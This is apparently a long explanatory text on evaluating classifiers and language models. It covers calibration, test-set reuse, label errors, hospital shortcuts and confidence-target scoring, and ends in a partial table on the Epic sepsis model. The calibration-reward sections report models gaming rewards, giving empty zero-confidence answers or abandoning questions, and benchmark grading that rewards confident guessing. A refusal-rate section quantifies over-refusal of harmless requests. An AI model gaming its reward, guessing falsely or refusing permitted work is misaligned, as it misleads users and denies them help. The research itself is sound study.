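Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by a single number T, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out cases. With two classes and a raw score s, the corrected probability is

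q = 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)).

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With two classes, the order of the cases doesn't change either. But decisions at thresholds other than 50% can change. For example, a payment with a score of −3 has a reported fraud probability of 4.7%, which rises to 18.2% if T is 2. A bank that flags payments above 9% would let this one through before the correction and flag it afterwards.

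More flexible corrections sometimes made results worse. Matrix scaling fits 10,100 parameters with 100 classes, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling raised the ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 25.5% and its test error from 27.8% to 38.8%.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newest designs, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were highly accurate and well calibrated compared with the networks of 2017, so they did not fit the earlier pattern of greater accuracy and worse calibration. They remained better calibrated after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger networks were more accurate but still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images.

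Minderer and colleagues then investigated why the families differed. One network's calibration error after temperature scaling was about 0.018 whether it was first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Training for longer made networks more accurate but worse calibrated. Neither result explained the gap between families, so they suspect that the networks' design is responsible, but this remains a guess because the families differ in many respects at once. The 2017 warning now seems to describe one generation of networks, although checking a new network's calibration still takes little effort.

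### Rebuilding two test sets

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning classifiers on the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets to see how much of the progress was real. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and labelled them following the original instructions. They then used both the old and new images to test classifiers from a decade of research.

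They split the change in a classifier's error between the old and new test sets into three parts:

(old test set − old population) + (old population − new population) + (new population − new test set).

Tuning on the old images produces the gap in the first bracket, a difference between the two kinds of images produces the gap in the second, and chance produces the gap in the third. At 95% confidence, chance can account for only about one percentage point, but accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

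| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on a normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, weakest | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

The order of the classifiers hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones, so the more accurate classifiers lost less. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the most recent classifiers should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to the new images being harder.

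These slopes partly reflect the ceiling at 100%. The best CIFAR-10 classifier lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest classifier's error rate did not quite double. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model that handles the ceiling. Suppose each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier's accuracy is then

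Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If we convert accuracies back with the inverse of Φ, uniformly harder images lower every classifier by the same amount. The last column of the table does this conversion. On CIFAR-10 the best and weakest classifiers lost equally, and on ImageNet the best classifier lost slightly more than AlexNet. This is still evidence against heavy overfitting, but it is weaker than slopes above 1 suggest.

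Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out overfitting that affected every classifier about equally. Detecting it would require a second test set drawn at random from the original images and kept hidden for years, and they knew of none for either data set.

### Why reusing a test set did little damage

In the worst case, reusing a test set distorts measured accuracy much more than Recht and colleagues observed. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises the theory. If researchers choose k classifiers before seeing any results on n test cases, the largest gap between measured and true accuracy is on the order of √(log k/n). If they choose each classifier in light of earlier results, the gap can reach the order of √(k/n). With 500 classifiers and ImageNet's 50,000 test images, these expressions give about 1 and 10 percentage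 points.

A participant could reach the higher figure without learning anything about the problem. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random yes-or-no guesses for 1,000 test cases, reverses the guesses in every set that scores below 50%, and then takes a majority vote of all the sets. Each set now agrees with the test labels slightly more than half the time by luck. The vote combines these small advantages, so its accuracy is about 60% on the test cases but still 50% on new ones.

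Researchers don't normally behave like this, and their classifiers also resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Only images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. By a simple calculation, the standard error of that difference on 50,000 images is about 0.17 points for two similar classifiers, instead of 0.28 points for independent ones. Mania and colleagues also calculated how many classifiers researchers could test with 95% confidence that every score is within one point of the truth. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 if researchers choose them in advance, and accounting for similarity allows about four times as many.

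Another explanation comes from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which presents a scoring method designed to protect competitions from overfitting. If researchers pay attention only to results that beat the previous best, they learn much less about the test cases than if they respond to every score. Research communities may follow this rule without intending to. The rule gives less protection on small test sets, where *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting.

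Competitions on the website Kaggle provide cleaner evidence than rebuilt test sets. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores it reveals only at the end. Most of these divisions are random, so a gap between the two scores can't come from harder images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) analysed 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compared public and private scores for all submissions, then for the top 10%. For competitions scored by accuracy, it also calculated how large the gaps would be by chance alone.

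They found little or no overfitting in most competitions. Among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Of the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247 and only 696 public test cases, so √(k/n) is about 7 and the worst-case theory guarantees nothing. Most of the outliers had very small test sets or data that hadn't been divided at random. In a competition on decoding brain activity, for example, the organisers had divided the data by person.

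Rankings can change a great deal even when scores barely change. If hundreds of participants have nearly equal scores, a chance difference of a fraction of a point can move someone many places, so Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks. Occasionally a change in rank has a clear cause. In a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, the team in first place on the public part of the test set fell to eighth on the private part. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

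*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Its evidence includes plots of the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores. These plots can't show how common large gaps are, so they are compatible with the finding that most competitions have small gaps.

Roelofs and colleagues even question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. They may be right about large test sets and participants acting in good faith, but the same doesn't follow for small test sets. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a puzzle benchmark run by ARC Prize, whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If 10,000 independent entries each had a true success rate of 50%, the luckiest would score about 69%.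 Real entries are far from independent, so the inflation is probably much smaller, but nobody can determine it from the scores alone. The Kaggle study also left out regression problems, where the answer is a number instead of a class.

### Which images and labels enter the test set

Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images were harder to classify than the old ones, even though both sets had passed the same kind of check. In this check, paid online workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. To measure its effect, Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, checked all the labels by hand, and varied only the selection frequency.

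| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by 14 points between test sets whose labels were all correct, about as much as it varied among all the tested convolutional networks since AlexNet. A test score therefore depends in large part on how clear-cut an image had to be for the organisers to accept it.

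One row is puzzling, because the old test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71, almost the same as that of the set on which accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained most of the drop in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). With only about ten workers per image, the measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate. An image chosen for its high estimate tends to have a true frequency below that estimate, just as the classifier with the best test score tends to do worse on new cases. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

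Test sets also contain labels that are simply wrong. Suppose a share e of the labels in a two-class problem is wrong at random. A classifier with a true accuracy of a then has an expected measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e)a.

If 5% of labels were wrong, two classifiers with true accuracies of 98% and 96% would score 93.2% and 91.4%. Both scores are too low, but the ranking is correct. Random label errors therefore make comparisons noisier without favouring either classifier.

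Systematic label errors can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose again that 5% of labels are wrong, but that the training labels contain the same mistakes, so a classifier can learn to repeat them. Classifier A is right on 99% of the correctly labelled cases and repeats the labellers' mistake on 20% of the others. Classifier B is right on 97% of the correctly labelled cases and repeats the mistake on 80% of the others. B has the higher measured accuracy (96.2% against 95.1%), even though A has the higher true accuracy (98.1% against 93.2%).

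In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag doubtful labels, then asked online workers to check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's test images.

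On ImageNet with corrected labels, they found that the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. Larger networks were more likely to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. The label errors already in ImageNet were too few to put the two networks in the wrong order. The risk is greater where labels are worse, as in a bank that learns of fraud only from customers who complain. An algorithm that checks labels by flagging doubtful cases can also miss mistakes that every classifier has learned to repeat.

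### Classifiers that recognise the hospital

A classifier can also score well by using a cue that predicts the label only in the data at hand. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUROC was 0.931 on other X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. About 34% of X-rays from one training system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The researchers also showed that a network could identify the hospital system from the image almost perfectly.

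They then isolated the cause by resampling the training data. In one version the two systems had equal prevalence, and in others one system had ten times the prevalence of the other. The tenfold difference raised the AUROC on held-out X-rays from the same two systems, but not on X-rays from the third. A developer who saw only the internal results would have preferred the networks trained on the unequal data.

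Setting aside a random part of the data for testing doesn't expose such a shortcut, since both parts contain the same hospitals. Camacho points out that a random split makes the test cases independent only of what analysts do after the split. If the same laboratory measured every sample, or the same machine took every image, both parts share its peculiarities. He advises developers to test under conditions like those of the intended use. A classifier for general practice should be tested on data from other laboratories, but for a classifier that will only be used in one hospital, two further groups of patients from that hospital may be enough. All measurements of one patient should go into the same part of the split.

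### What the experiments hold fixed

Zech and colleagues changed only the prevalence in the training data, so they could attribute the better internal scores to that change. The Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues isolates the effect of reusing test sets in a similar way, because the public and private test cases come from the same population. For the same reason, it cannot show how a classifier would do on a different population. In several competitions where organisers had not divided the data at random, Roelofs and colleagues found substantial gaps between public and private scores. They suggest that such shifts in the data may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

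Some experiments change the population in a controlled way. Minderer and colleagues tested their classifiers on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration generally worsened as severity increased, though calibration worsened more slowly for the newest designs. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on corrupted ones. A developer who chooses a network by its calibration on ordinary images could therefore pick a size that is worse calibrated on corrupted ones.

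Customers and thieves respond to a bank's fraud classifier, whereas nobody responds to the classifier in these experiments, and blurring a photograph doesn't change what it shows. Once the bank starts blocking payments, thieves change their methods, and investigators mostly check the payments that the classifier flags, which affects the labels for the next round of training. If there are too many false alarms, managers may raise the threshold. The population, the labels and the threshold then change together, in response to the classifier and to one another. A random split of past payments can't reveal these changes, because those payments were made before the classifier was in use.

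## Experiments on language models graded right or wrong

A language model is a neural network that generates text, and developers often evaluate one as they would a classifier. They test it on a benchmark, a public set of questions with correct answers as labels, and report its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. But a language model can also reply "I don't know", and most benchmarks score that reply the same as a wrong answer.

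### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading answers as right or wrong encourages models to state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

If a right answer earns one point and any other reply earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, Model A replies "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets four right. Model B scores 64 and Model A scores 60, although B gives 36 wrong answers and A gives none.

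Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The exception is WildBench, where another language model marks replies from 1 to 10. Under its marking guide, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply containing a falsehood.

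The errors begin before any right-or-wrong grading, when developers train a model on log loss to match the probabilities of a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that is calibrated in a weak sense should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but developers who want high benchmark scores have a reason not to do this. This explanation for why hallucinations persist is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it by training models under different grading rules.

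### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. The table applies these deductions to the two models.

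| Target | Points lost per wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

The average score per question is net benefit, with right answers as the true positives and wrong answers as the false positives. Ordinary benchmark grading corresponds to a target of zero, so a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer.

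School examiners have used such deductions for decades, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence target. If the deduction is hidden, a model that answers whenever it is at least 50% confident will beat a more cautious one under a mild penalty and lose to it under a harsh one. Stating the target lets a model do best at any target by answering only when its confidence exceeds that target. They also want to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate tests for hallucination would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

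The scheme has limits, some of which they acknowledge. It treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong birthday. It also suits single answers better than longer responses such as biographies, which may contain several errors. The deduction only creates an incentive, so a model that overestimates its chance of being right will still answer too often.

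### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers often improve a model's answers with reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, a program checks them against an answer key, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing, as the benchmarks do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state a confidence q in its answer. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

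z − (q − z)².

The second term is the Brier score, a strictly proper score. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence to state is therefore p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, a better answer always earns more.

A reward for calibration alone lacks this property, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and assigning it zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.00, the best possible values, but its accuracy was also 0.00.

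Log loss is also strictly proper, but it fails as a replacement for the Brier term. With truthful confidence, the expected reward becomes

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The expected reward is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and about −0.19 for one with a 50% chance of being right. It stays negative until the chance of being right, p, reaches about 65%, so a model with a lower chance would score higher on average by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong. This happens because log loss has no upper limit. At truthful confidence p, the log loss is higher by log((1 − p)/p) for a right answer than for a wrong one, and for small p this exceeds the one point awarded for being right. Under the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1.

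Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure with an artificial task. The model was given up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. When trained with the log loss reward, it nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was zero. When trained with the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time. The log loss version did not fail this way on ordinary questions, where it scored 59.5% against 62.1% for the Brier version.

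Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error on the kind of question used in training and on other kinds.

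| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other kinds | Calibration error, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (HotpotQA tests) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Before training (mathematics tests) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
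| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The researchers also told the Brier-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so a further test separated the effects of the two changes. On HotpotQA, giving the same instruction to the correctness-trained model lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model without the analysis had an error of 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. It also lowered the error on HotpotQA for two other models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

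A separate classifier can estimate confidence nearly as well as the Brier-trained model. Damani and colleagues trained one to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, and on mathematics it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the Brier-trained model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). After training on HotpotQA, the Brier-trained model did better on unfamiliar kinds of question (AUROC 0.68 against 0.58).

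The correctness-trained model stated 85% to 100% confidence on almost everything. This happened to match its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, so it looked well calibrated there.

Training with the Brier score did not make the answers more accurate. The Brier-trained model still got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, about as many as the model trained on correctness alone. Users can use its stated confidence to discard doubtful answers, but someone has to choose the threshold and apply it.

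### Which rewards can be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards encourage both truthful confidence and the best available answer. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Truthful confidence requires

f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c ≥ 0,

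because the expected reward then rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards. With truthful confidence, a small increase in p raises the expected reward at a rate of f(p) − g(p). This gap never shrinks as p grows, so better answers never earn less as long as f is at least as large as g when confidence is close to zero.

The rewards that pass both tests turn out to be averages of the scores that Kalai and colleagues proposed, apart from constants. Imagine that a model stating confidence c takes a quiz at every target between 0 and 1 and answers only where the target is below c. If w(t) is the weight on target t, then

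f(c) = ∫₀^c w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀^c w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt.

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these become 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The Brier reward therefore covers many confidence targets at once, just as the Brier score covers many cost ratios.

Doubling the Brier term breaks the second condition. The expected reward under truthful confidence becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A model should then give up on any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, using mathematics problems and a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. The table gives accuracy after training with four rewards.

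| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 39.4% |
| Correctness, Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 38.0% |
| Correctness, doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, log loss term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the two faulty rewards caused the largest proportional losses in accuracy on the hard questions, which fits the prediction that a model will give up where it is least likely to be right. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model gave up completely. Accuracy recovered when the researchers reduced the log loss term to about a fifth, which removes the incentive to give up at any confidence above 1/203.

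Training doesn't always follow the incentives that the theory describes. The doubled Brier term created an incentive to give up on the hard Big-Math problems too, but the model's accuracy there barely fell. Conversely, a reward of c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one passes both tests, but training with it still led to accuracy 13 to 20 points lower on DeepMath than training with the correctness reward. The log loss reward also did far more damage here than in Damani and colleagues' experiment on similar questions. The two groups used different model sizes and training settings, so the reason is unclear.

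### Using confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) therefore had the model state two numbers, its confidence a in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning. They kept Damani and colleagues' reward but subtracted a multiple of (a − r)² when the answer was right and a multiple of r² when it was wrong.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. On six other sets of questions, covering general knowledge and complex reasoning, the average calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for Damani and colleagues' method, and accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 46.0%. On mathematics, accuracy was 56.5%, almost as high as the 56.9% from training on correctness alone, and the calibration error was 0.18 instead of 0.40.

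The new terms also change which confidence earns the most. If both multiples equal λ, the expected reward is highest when

a = p/(1 + λp(1 − p)).

With λ = 1 and an even chance of being right, the best confidence to state is 40%, so the combined reward is no longer proper and favours understatement. Understatement may help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, even if the stated confidence in the reasoning carries no information. But it can't be the whole explanation, because calibration error on the other question sets was even lower, at 0.15, when Lee and Lee kept only the penalty on wrong answers, which made truthful confidence in the answer optimal again.

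### Teaching a model when to abstain

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether Qwen3-14B would follow a confidence target, t. They used the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues suggest, multiplied by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The test had 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open.

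Stating the target was not enough to make the model answer only when its chance of being right exceeded that target. With targets of 65% and 85%, it answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. If it had followed the targets, fewer than 35% of its answers would have been wrong at the lower target and fewer than 15% at the higher one.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, using the score as the reward. In the second, they left the model unchanged and used a second component, the selector, to decide which of its answers to release. The selector was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. They compared the selector with a simpler filter based on the original model's own assessment of each answer. The figures below are averages over both targets,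 and the reinforcement learning row shows the highest-scoring of the four versions they tried.

| Method | TriviaQA, answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open, answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the target | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
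| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning cut wrong answers on TriviaQA from about 34 per 100 questions to about 6, but it also cut right answers by more than half, from about 45 per 100. The trained selector gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and its advantage over the simple filter was well outside the margin of error. On NQ-Open, however, every method scored worse than never answering. The researchers had calibrated the selector and the filter on TriviaQA, and that calibration did not carry over well enough.

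The training reward does matter. In an earlier experiment with the same model, Terven and colleagues compared a reward that penalised wrong answers with the usual right-or-wrong reward. When scoring also penalised wrong answers, the version trained with the penalty scored 0.167 higher on TriviaQA and 0.309 higher on NQ-Open than the version trained with the usual reward. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim about incentives, although the better version still scored below zero on NQ-Open.

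Part of the difficulty is how reinforcement learning uses the score. The algorithm compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others' average. If every reply attempts an answer, raising the target lowers all their scores by the same amount and leaves the differences unchanged. The model can learn from the higher penalty only if some of its replies are already "I don't know". In the version shown in the table, raising the target from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered by only two percentage points. With the selector, the share fell from about 41% to 21%.

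The answer key also caused errors, because the researchers marked an answer as right only if it matched an accepted wording. One annotator, with help from ChatGPT, reviewed 150 replies and found that 40 of the 62 marked as wrong were right. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole test, and correcting these labels hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. But a strict key can penalise right answers that are phrased differently, and in training this teaches the model to abstain on questions it could have answered.

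The models these four groups trained have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. The incentives are calculated the same way at any size, but how well a model estimates its own chance of being right may depend on its size.

### Refusal rate

Safety evaluators instead grade whether a model refuses a harmful request, such as one for help with building a weapon. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. If harmful requests are the positive class, this is recall. A model that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate. Evaluators therefore also need harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, to measure specificity, the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse.

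Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. Model X refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 270 of the harmless ones, and Model Y refuses 90 and 18. X has the higher refusal rate on harmful requests (sensitivity), 95% against 90%, but its specificity, the share of harmless requests it doesn't refuse, is 70%, compared with 98% for Y. The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0.65 for X and 0.88 for Y. A model that refuses every request would score zero, as would one that refuses none.

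With nine harmless requests for every harmful one, answering one harmful request affects the index as much as refusing nine harmless ones. X refuses five more harmful requests than Y, but also 252 more harmless ones, or about 50 for each extra harmful one. A developer might accept that ratio to block instructions on making a biological weapon but not to block insulting jokes, so these two kinds of harmful request need separate figures.

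Specificity depends on which harmless requests the evaluators include. Almost any model will answer questions about cooking and travel. A nurse's question about overdoses, or a security engineer's question about malware, is much harder to tell apart from a harmful request.

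## What deployed systems have shown

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the labels, the cases and the scoring rule. In a working hospital or school, the labels are limited to what the records contain, staff decide how to act on a prediction, and their decisions affect the outcome being predicted. Because of any of these differences, a model can do well on the chosen measure without leading to good results.

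### A health programme that predicted cost

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) investigated one that affected millions of people. It was meant to find the patients who most needed care, but the developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need because sick people usually cost more to treat. But Black patients have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick White patients.

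The study covered about 43,500 White and 6,100 Black patients at one academic hospital, which automatically selected anyone with a score in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No measure computed against the cost labels could have exposed this. Suppose care costs $2,000 a year per condition for White patients and $1,500 for Black patients, and an algorithm predicts every patient's cost exactly. A White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four both get a score of $6,000. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it ranks the sicker patient no higher. Obermeyer and colleagues also found in the real data that patients with equal scores went on to have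 similar costs whatever their race. More data or a better training method would have reproduced the disparity more exactly. The researchers found the disparity only because they compared the scores with other information, such as signs of uncontrolled illness.

Changing the label reduced the disparity. When the researchers trained their own versions on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group if the label was cost and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined cost and health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. Only the label differed between versions, so it must have caused the change. These results concern who would get a place and don't show whether the patients' health would improve.

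### The case for a convenient label

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers record it for every patient in the same unit, and it is available soon after the year ends. An insurer that wants to save money may also be interested in cost itself, in which case the label matches the goal and any objection has to be to the goal.

The alternatives to the cost label are also proxies. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so it misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor, many of whom the cost label also misses. Thomas and Uminsky point out that the stroke model, which picked out frequent users of health care, had the same weakness because its label was a billing code and not the stroke itself.

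These arguments support using a proxy that someone has checked against other evidence about the goal, and are weaker when nobody has. Thomas and Uminsky report that YouTube treated more hours of viewing as a sign that viewers were happier with its videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says this favoured conspiracy theories because people who distrust other media keep watching. His account is plausible but is one engineer's testimony, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues measured the gap between the label and the goal.

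### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and doctors often struggle to recognise it early. More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that repeatedly scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it.

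In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they re-evaluated patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

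Even these figures overstate the model's usefulness, because an alert helps most when doctors haven't yet acted. Only 183 of the patients the model identified had not received antibiotics in time, and 60% of those it missed had received them in time. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| Patients with sepsis | Model raised an alert | Model missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
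| Received antibiotics in time | 660 | about 1,025 | 39% |
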